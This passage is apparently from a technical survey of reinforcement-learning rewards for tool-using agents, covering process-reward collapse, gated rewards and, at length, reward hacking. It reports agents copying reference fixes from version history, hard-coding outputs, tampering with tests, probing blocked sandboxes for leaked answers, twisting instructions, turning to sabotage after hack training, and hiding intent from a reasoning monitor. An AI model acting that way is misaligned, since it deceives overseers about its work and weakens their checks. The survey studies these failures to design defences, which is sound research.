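CLEANER puts each repair into the training data as a first attempt, with no error before it, so the model doesn't practise recovery when it trains on these trajectories. To preserve the 7B Qwen2.5 model's ability to debug, Xu and colleagues rewrote only 70% of its trajectories and left the rest unchanged. That model improved from 40.2% to 44.6% on AIME 2024 and from 27.3% to 31.0% on AIME 2025, but the paper does not compare this mixture with rewriting every trajectory.

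With rewriting switched off, errors stayed in the agent's context and accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points. This is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that rarely fails can lose much of its ability to recover without a large drop in overall accuracy. If 10% of attempts contain an error and the success rate on those attempts falls from 60% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by only 3 points.

The evidence for RoC is a single example in which a call to a Python algebra library failed, and the trained model discussed the cause, rewrote the check more simply and reached the right answer. This shows that the model could still recover, but not how often it did. Neither team placed its agent and an ordinarily trained one in the same state after an error, as Zhu and colleagues did to measure what outcome-only training teaches.

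Losing the ability to recover from errors would matter less for an agent that makes few errors of its own, but more on unfamiliar tasks, where errors become common again, and when tools are unreliable.

### Failures the agent did not cause

None of these experiments trained an agent on tools that break. Su and colleagues list partial outages and noisy tool output among the failures they did not cover. The agent's earlier behaviour is at fault in all four of their planted mistakes, so an agent that attributes every failure to its own actions would be right in all of these cases. After a dropped connection, such an agent might change a correct call when it should repeat it. Their BFCL results suggest the same gap, since the gains were smallest in conversations where a function the agent needs is missing. Qwen3 4B improved from 19.0% to 19.5% in those conversations, compared with 18.0% to 25.0%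 in ordinary ones.

ReGRPO uses real failures, but they too come from a wrong tool or argument. In the code-repair study, another model wrote the faulty program, so the agent learned to fix mistakes it had not made. But the editor and the tests always worked, and the solution was always to write a better program.

Like TFAS, RoC counts an outage against the agent. Even when the agent correctly repeats the call, RoC will probably drop the attempt if cleaner successful attempts are available.

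CLEANER could teach an agent the wrong lesson when an error doesn't come from the agent's own code. If the agent repeats a call after a brief outage, the two calls are identical, and the software deletes the record of the outage, so the agent can't learn from it that repeating the call was right. If a service is down for good and the agent switches to a substitute, the code probably changes a lot, so the software replaces the reasoning as well. The cleaned trajectory then shows the agent choosing the substitute immediately, and its reasoning may refer to a failure that is no longer there. An agent trained on enough such examples could learn to avoid a service that usually works. The software that runs the tools can often tell a server error from a `TypeError`, so a designer could restrict the rewriting to errors that come from the agent's own code.

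## When a reward for good steps rises and results fall

A designer can have a judging model score every turn, not only repairs, and add those scores to the reward for the result. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, did this with an agent that edits film trailers. The judge's scores kept rising during training while the edits got worse.

### The video-editing agent and its judge

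The agent is Qwen3.5-9B, which can read images as well as text. It works in a shell with Python and FFmpeg, a program for cutting and mixing video. Eight more tools let it look at frames, measure sound and check its own files. It has 100 turns per task and can make several tool calls in one turn. The tasks come from real films and their released trailers, and there are four types:

- **Content Selection:** choose which shots belong in a stretch of the trailer.
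- **Narrative Sequencing:** put shuffled shots in order.
- **Rough Cut:** choose where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut:** place dialogue, music and transitions, and render the video.

The outcome reward runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the files the agent leaves behind. A program scores the first two types against the real trailer. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, does part of the scoring for Rough Cut and all of it for Fine Cut. The reward is 0 if a file is missing or malformed.

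A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judges the turns. A turn gets +1 for useful new evidence, a verified correction or an edit that advances the task. Routine work, such as saving a file or reporting progress, gets 0, and errors get −1. Repetition also gets −1, but only if the agent runs the identical command three turns in a row and gets the same output. The judge scores each turn three times, and training uses the average $r_{i,t}$ for turn $t$ of attempt $i$:

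$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \text{mean}_t}{\text{std}_t}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the result. The mean and standard deviation cover the scores for the same turn number across all attempts at the task. The weight $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates.

### More inspection and fewer finished edits

After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent had learned to keep gathering evidence without committing to an edit. In tests on six films not used in training, 44.1% of its attempts hit a turn or token limit before it finished, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training. It made 166 tool calls per attempt instead of 52, and looked at 144 images instead of 84.

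In Content Selection it scored 0.48, down from 0.66 before training. An agent that selected every shot would also have scored 0.48.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that inspection and reflection helped early in training, but that the fixed weight then led the agent to overuse them. The scoring rules could produce this effect. Suppose four attempts reach turn 30. Three look at new frames and get +1, while the fourth has seen enough and ends with a short report, which gets 0. The process term then adds 0.25 to the advantage of looking further and subtracts 0.75 from the advantage of stopping. If all four attempts lead to equally good edits, nothing offsets this difference, so training favours looking further until attempts start to run out of turns.

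A similar collapse can happen without tools. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model on mathematics, rewarding it only with a judge's score for its reasoning. Accuracy first rose to 44.0%, then stalled as the responses grew longer. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's score reached its maximum.

### Reducing the process weight to zero

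Zhao and colleagues went back to the model as it was at update 20 and continued training with a shrinking weight. For update $u$ between 20 and 30,

$$\lambda = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

The weight falls to 0.06 by update 25 and to zero at update 30. After that, the reward depends only on the outcome. The table gives average scores, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Task type | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Weight reduced to zero |
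|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.66 (22) | 0.82 (35) | 0.48 (70) | 0.80 (32) |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.30 (15) | 0.50 (32) | 0.46 (85) | 0.55 (53) |
| Rough Cut | 0.21 (22) | 0.36 (38) | 0.28 (85) | 0.35 (54) |
| Fine Cut | 0.15 (87) | 0.20 (65) | 0.24 (85) | 0.29 (76) |
| All tasks | 0.28 (42) | 0.41 (45) | 0.33 (82) | 0.45 (57) |

On Fine Cut, the shrinking weight beat outcome-only training by 45%. On the other three types together, the two were about level.

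Fine Cut may benefit because its attempts mix good and bad turns. The judge rated 17% of the untrained agent's turns in Fine Cut as good and 36% as bad, compared with 43% to 55% good and only 9% to 12% bad in the other types. An outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, so the agent learns less from it when good and bad turns are mixed. Fine Cut attempts were also about 87 turns long before training, which left little room for extra inspection. That may be why even the fixed weight helped there.

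Once its weight is zero, the process reward can no longer pull training away from the outcome, but the agent can keep the habits it learned. Twenty updates later, it still looked at 130 images per attempt, and 6.2% of its attempts hit a limit. The schedule also depends on knowing when to stop using the process reward. Zhao and colleagues chose the timing after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and another task would need its own schedule. They trained each version only once, and the Fine Cut test has only 26 tasks, with four attempts at each.

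*What Broke & Why* recommends on-policy distillation, a process signal with no learned judge for the agent to exploit. A teacher model shows the agent what it would have written at each token. This depends on having a good teacher. Zhao and colleagues tried a version in which the teacher was a frozen copy of the untrained agent with extra information. When the teacher was given reference answers, the agent scored 0.28, no better than before training. When it was given Gemini's suggestions for each turn, the agent's score fell to 0.04, and the agent stopped after about 12 turns. These runs used one attempt per task, whereas the reward-based runs used eight.

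### Gated accumulation for software repair

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, trained a 3B model to fix faults in software within 15 turns. An attempt earns:

- −2 if the agent never submits its work
- −1 if it submits without changing any code
- 0 if its change fails the tests
- 10 if its change passes

Each turn can earn another 0.4: 0.1 for correct format, 0.1 for a tool call that runs, and 0.2 for using the shell, the editor or the submit command. If these rewards are added up, an agent that searches files for all 15 turns and never submits earns 15 × 0.4 − 2 = 4, while one that submits a failing change on turn 6 earns 2.4. The trained model learned to repeat the search command `grep` until it ran out of turns.

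Sun and colleagues' remedy, Gated Reward Accumulation, withholds the step rewards unless the agent submits a change. (The printed formula would also withhold them when the change fails the tests, but in the paper's description and experiments such a change still earns them.) The endless search now earns −2 and the failing change still earns 2.4, so step rewards no longer give the agent a reason to avoid submitting. ReCode's gate is stricter and rewards good reasoning only when the program passes every test.

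The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Model | Submitted | Submitted a change | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| Rewards added up, 100 steps | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6% | 17.2% | 0.2% |

The gate prevented the collapse, but the model did not get better at fixing software. By step 75, about 71% of attempts ended in an empty submission, with no change to the code, up from 28% before this training. The outcome reward encourages this because an empty submission earns −1, while failing to submit earns −2. When no attempt in a group changes the code, GRPO reinforces the empty submissions.

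With this gate, an agent can also increase its reward somewhat by adding unnecessary turns before it submits. A failing change submitted on turn 15 receives a reward of 6, compared with 2.4 on turn 6. Giving step rewards only when the task is solved would remove this incentive, but submissions and code changes rose more slowly with that gate than with one that required only a submission. Almost no tasks were solved, so agents almost never received step rewards under the stricter gate.

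*What Broke & Why* describes the same dilemma in web agents. When every step earned its own reward, the agents kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form, but a strict gate on rewards gave agents early in training no signal. The paper recommends always rewarding correct structure and safety, and rewarding progress only when the page's state confirms it. Rewards for efficiency should depend on success, loosely at first and strictly once the agent sometimes succeeds.

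### Ranking only the failed attempts

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, a 35B agent from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. When training its tool-calling model, the team used process scores only for attempts that failed. A judging model checks each attempt against a list of requirements, and the score is the share that the attempt meets. The advantage is

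$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5\,[\text{attempt } i \text{ failed}]\,A_i^{\text{proc}}$$

where the bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and $A_i^{\text{proc}}$ compares the failed attempts only with one another. The team's reason is that a successful attempt already meets every requirement, so scoring it again would count the same thing twice. In a group with one success and three failures, the advantages could be:

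| Attempt | Requirements met | Result only | With process score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Near miss | 80% | −0.58 | +0.04 |
| Halfway attempt | 40% | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| No progress | 0% | −0.58 | −1.19 |

The process score can no longer rank one success above another, so it gives the agent no reason to add steps to an attempt that already works. Repeating a step earns nothing, because each requirement counts only once. But if every attempt fails, the agent learns only from the judge's score.

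Tan and colleagues did the opposite and compared process scores only among correct answers, because long, wrong answers that the judge scored highly seemed to have caused their collapse. With this restriction, the 7B model reached 51.3% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 46.3% for outcome-only training. Multiplying the two rewards also avoided the collapse but reached only 46.7%.

The two arrangements suit different stages of learning. By the end of Tan and colleagues' outcome-only run, 69% of groups gave no signal because their answers were all correct or all wrong. Ranking the correct answers made the all-correct groups useful again. The Agents-A1 team trained on 64 hard tasks that their model often nearly solved, so most of the information was in the failures. That leaves their model more exposed to the kind of exploitation that Tan and colleagues saw.

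The published results can't show whether the Agents-A1 arrangement helped. The score on τ²-Bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, rose from 32.5% to 82.5%, but that gain combines the effects of imitation learning and reinforcement learning. The starting score is also doubtful, since Qwen's developers report 81.2% for the same model before this training.

### BoT-GRPO and the smallest safe set of rewards

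Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, keep the step reward on throughout training but limit its size. Each token $t$ in response $k$ gets

$$r_t^{(k)} = w_g\,G_k + w_s\,S_t^{(k)}$$

where $G_k$ scores the whole response and $S_t^{(k)}$ scores the part around the token. The method compares each token with the average over all tokens in the group, weighted so that long and short responses count equally.

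In the team's mathematics experiment, $w_g$ is 3, $w_s$ is 0.5 and step scores lie between −1 and 1. Ignoring a small format term, every token in a right answer gets at least 2.5 and every token in a wrong one gets at most 0.5. The step score therefore can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one, and adding steps doesn't increase the total. But when every answer is wrong, the $w_g$ term is the same for all of them, so only the step scores distinguish them.

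The team's main experiment trained a 3B model to write small web applications in React, a JavaScript library. The model writes each program once, without seeing any errors. Training penalizes lines that cause compiler errors or style warnings, and penalizes nearby lines more weakly. With these penalties, over 80% of programs compiled by step 40, while ordinary GRPO needed about 90 steps to reach that rate.

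Yang and colleagues then looked for the fewest rewards that would still prevent hacking. With rewards from only the compiler and a style checker, about 74% of programs compiled, but many displayed a blank page. One program displayed a heading, two input boxes and a string of meaningless words. Limiting the step reward would not have prevented this, because the main reward was easy to exploit. The same problem occurs when agents pass tests without solving the task.

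Adding a language model that read the code and judged whether it did the job removed the blank pages. A second judge that looked at a screenshot improved the appearance further but was not essential. When the second judge also identified faulty lines, and that feedback was given full weight, the compile rate fell 24 percentage points from its peak. The drop was only 2 points when one call scored the screenshot and a separate call found the faulty lines. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run.

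One of the mathematics rules would suit agents that need to recover from errors poorly. Once the judge marks a step as wrong, every later step scores zero. This worked much better than scoring each step independently, from which the model learned almost nothing. But when an agent runs code, a repair comes after the error, so under this rule it would earn no step credit and could be rewarded only through the final result.

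## When agents pass the tests without solving the task

Agents can exploit an outcome reward, just as they can exploit a judge of their steps, because code can pass the tests without solving the task. If the only test for the digit-sum program checks that it prints 115, `print(115)` passes. An agent may also find and copy the reference solution, or tamper with the test software so that it reports a pass. In each case the agent earns the full outcome reward and any bonus that depends on a correct result.

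### Agents that fetched the answer during training

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9B Qwen3.5 model to repair software. About 6,000 training tasks came from SWE-smith, a collection of real Python projects with bugs deliberately added. The reward depended on whether the agent's changes passed each project's tests.

During training, some agents fetched the original source code from the project's version history or the internet instead of working out the repair. The bugs were artificial, so the original source already contained the right code. The team would not have detected this from the reward alone, because a copied fix receives the same reward as one the agent worked out. They found examples by having AI agents read the recorded attempts.

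He and colleagues left the reward unchanged but restricted the environment by disabling version-control commands, hiding the project's history and blocking all network connections except those to approved services. With these safeguards, training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. They do not report how often agents had fetched the source, or how a model trained without the safeguards would have scored.

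### Training on tasks that agents can exploit

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, measured what a model learns from such tasks. They used two versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and had already trained each to follow a different written constitution. The two constitutions contained the same rules, including one against gaming evaluations, but gave different reasons for following them.

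The hackable training used coding tasks from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. These included bug fixes and competition problems whose tests the agent could read and sometimes edit. Training lasted 50 steps, with eight attempts at each of 40 tasks per step. The comparison training also lasted 50 steps but used SWE-smith tasks, and the software restored the original tests before scoring, so the agent gained nothing by editing them.

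The team then tested the models on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, 204 programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A correct program cannot pass, so every pass counts as an exploit. The prompt includes an instruction to stop and report faulty tests. The table gives the share of tasks that each model exploited.

| Model | After ordinary coding training | After hackable training |
|---|---|---|
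| Rules assigned by the constitution | 0.5% | 52% |
| Rules derived from American interests | 6.4% | 13% |
| Original gpt-oss-20b, no constitution | – | 38% |

The effect is large for the first model, but for the second it is a difference of only about 14 tasks, and each model had only one run of ordinary training. Repeat runs of the hackable training varied so much that even the gap between 52% and 13% may not reflect a real difference between the two constitutions.

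The two kinds of training also differed in more than whether an agent could exploit the tests, because only the hackable set included competition problems, which resemble LiveCodeBench more closely than bug fixes do. Ordinary tasks can also be exploitable. The agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* found exploits in tasks from SWE-smith too. Whether an agent can exploit a task depends partly on what else it can access.

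In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard competition problems. They based the reward on a test program with known weaknesses. To separate real from apparent progress, they also audited the results with a stricter program that did not affect the reward. When the prompt described the weaknesses, the share of solutions that passed the weak program rose, but the share that passed the strict one stayed near zero.

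Prompts that prohibited the exploits delayed and reduced them but did not prevent them. Models that had previously trained on documents about the test software also came to use exploits when the prompt did not mention the weaknesses. The strict program would have been a better reward because it blocks all three exploits the team studied. But after the training on documents, most of the Qwen models' passes on the strict program came from hard-coding the expected answers.

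### Misbehaviour beyond the tests

Learning to exploit tests can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic trained a model on documents describing exploits and then on real coding environments from the development of Claude Sonnet 3.7, choosing ones it knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to exploit the tests and also began to attempt sabotage, which the training had not rewarded. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues note that its reasoning was sometimes misaligned even when its final response appeared safe.

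IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* lists three remedies from the study: preventing the exploits, making safety training more diverse, and "inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. Inoculation prompting almost eliminated blatant misalignment, and Anthropic has confirmed that it uses the method to train Claude. The method probably works because a model with permission to exploit tests does not learn to associate success with breaking rules. But the reward is unchanged, so the model can still learn to exploit the tests.

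Later experiments found less misbehaviour beyond reward hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on their hackable tasks using reinforcement learning alone. The models later exploited new kinds of environment, but the researchers did not see egregious misalignment. Khursheed and colleagues found egregiously misaligned answers in at most 0.5% of responses after each kind of training. Anthropic had first trained its model on documents about exploits, which may explain part of the difference, but the models and tasks also differed.

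### Searching for fixes that are not there

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether current models search for a task's official fix even when it is unavailable. Nine models made three attempts at each of 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. They could read the code and propose a fix but not edit anything. Gui removed later versions from the project histories and blocked the network, so any search for the official fix would fail.

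Nearly every model searched anyway. They typically tried to solve the task themselves first and, when they got stuck, looked through the version history for later changes. Some went on to search the history's internal storage and then the rest of the disk. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the original copy of the project. It searched several places, found nothing and went back to writing its own plan.

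Gui reports which tasks prompted a search, but not the overall rates. The table covers nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. It leaves out the tenth, a problem with build settings, because searching the installed packages could be an ordinary part of solving it.

| Model | Tasks with a search, out of nine |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 and M3.1 Flash | 8 each |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 each |
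| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, MiMo V2.6 Flash | 3 each |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 each |

These counts may overstate cheating. Gui's most serious category includes listing the libraries installed on the machine, which a programmer might do for honest reasons. All the models received the same instructions, so the study does not show whether a warning would have reduced the searches.

Gui infers that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. The behaviour in *Agent Lightning v1.0* makes that plausible, but Gui did not examine how these models were trained. The habit could also start earlier. *Countdown-Code* found that models can learn it during earlier fine-tuning when just 1% of the examples are exploits, and that it resurfaces during reinforcement learning. A model could also have learned it from human examples, since programmers often look up existing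 fixes.

### How much instructions help

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks. Monitoring software logged any access to those files, so the results did not depend on a judge's opinion. Five models attempted each task once under each of five instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the model accessed the files.

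| Model | No instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using a possible leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

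The runs counted in the first column may not be deliberate cheating. A note in the folder, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but does not forbid opening them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, since a designer who knew about a leak would close it. The general warning roughly halved the rate for four models, but Gemini's rate rose by 12 points. That increase could be chance, though in one run Gemini reclassified copying the solution as valid problem-solving in its reasoning. GLM-5.2 reasoned that the most specific instruction, which banned reading the files, did not ban running them.

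Anthropic also found that discouraging reward hacking in the prompt reduced it but did not eliminate it in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's system card, the model exploited 37.5% of impossible coding problems normally and 20.0% with such a prompt.

A model's rate of reward hacking on one benchmark poorly predicts its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran all their models except Gemini, four in total, on two other tests of reward hacking. These models exploited 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but at most 2% of tasks in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four in the table above but the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

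### When repairs keep failing

An agent whose code keeps failing can try another repair or look for a way to exploit the tests. Repairs are less likely to succeed on harder tasks, which makes an exploit relatively more attractive. Roth and colleagues found more exploits on harder tasks, as did Thaman (2026), whose *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models that use tools.

Failed repairs can lead to exploits, but an agent may also take an easy shortcut straight away. Gui's models usually searched after getting stuck, but in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* half of the first exploits came in the first quarter of a run. The planted folder was easy to find, so an agent could come across the answer before trying anything else. Those timings also come from runs with the general warning, in which Gemini accounted for 52 of the 113 runs with an exploit.

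Training reinforces whichever choices pass the tests. The next table shows GRPO advantages for two groups of four attempts, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. On the easier task, the agent passes once by repairing its code, passes once by exploiting the tests, and fails twice without exploiting them. On the harder task, it passes once by exploiting the tests and fails three times without exploiting them.

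| Attempt | Exploit counts as a pass (1) | Exploit counts as a failure (0) | Exploit is penalised (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, repair | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Easier task, exploit | +1.00 | −0.58 | −1.41 |
| Easier task, each honest failure | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Harder task, exploit | +1.73 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Harder task, each honest failure | −0.58 | 0 | +0.58 |

If the exploit goes unnoticed on the harder task, the attempt that used it gets all the positive credit. An attempt that fixed three errors and nearly finished gets −0.58, the same as one that gave up. Penalising the exploit reverses the signs, but then every attempt that failed without the exploit gets +0.58, including one that gave up at once, so the agent still does not learn to prefer repair.

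*SimHack* (2026) reports training results that fit this pattern. Exploits appeared earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orderings. The paper suggests that honest successes are rare on the later, harder problems, so they compete less with any exploit the model has found. Exploits also appeared earlier when more attempts were sampled per problem, because the model had more chances to find one. Both methods are common ways to help a model learn from hard problems, so training that uses them needs closer checks on how the model passes the tests.

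### Better tests, closed environments and better rewards

The right remedy depends on whether the submitted code is actually correct.

| Exploit | Is the submitted code correct? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding the expected outputs | No | Test on inputs the agent has not seen |
| Interfering with the tests or test software | Usually not | Score the code in a separate environment with the original tests |
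| Copying the reference solution | Yes | Remove the solution from the agent's reach, or check how the agent obtained it |

Better tests can catch hard-coded answers, but they can't distinguish a copied fix from one the agent worked out itself. Rewards for clean execution or good tool calls don't help either, since copied code usually runs without error. A reward for good reasoning that applies only when the tests pass would still be available to an agent that copied the solution.

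Restricting an agent's environment can prevent many exploits. When the coding company Cursor sealed version histories and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score on a coding benchmark fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the environment cut the rate of exploits by 87.7% without lowering task success.

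However, blocking one exploit can leave others open. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. Three strong models, instructed to look for exploits, found them in 22% of the tasks. They found exploits in 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, often more than one kind per task.

The AI company Poolside had a similar experience with its own model, which it describes in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Staff became suspicious when the model's score jumped on one benchmark but not on others. They removed the leaked version history, then found further exploits, including some that changing the benchmark alone could not prevent. For example, an agent may need the internet to do its work but can also use it to find the answer.

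Changing the reward is most useful in such cases, provided a monitor can detect the exploit. Suppose passing the tests earns 1 and failing earns 0, an undetected exploit always passes, and an honest repair succeeds 60% of the time. If detected exploits earn 0, the monitor must catch more than 40% of them before repair has the higher average reward. If they earn −1, it must catch more than 20%. On a hard task where repair succeeds 5% of the time, the thresholds are 95% and 47.5%. Detection therefore has to be most reliable on the tasks where agents are most likely to get stuck.

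*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties with inoculation prompting on Qwen3-4B in a coding environment where the model could overwrite the tests. The best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment the model could not exploit.

Rewarding honesty in a different setting worked less well. Khursheed and colleagues mixed questions about their constitution into the hackable training and rewarded answers that followed its rules. These questions made up about a quarter of the training text, and some were about not gaming a metric. The models still exploited coding tests just as often. A monitor can also lose its value once it affects the reward. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to hide its intent.
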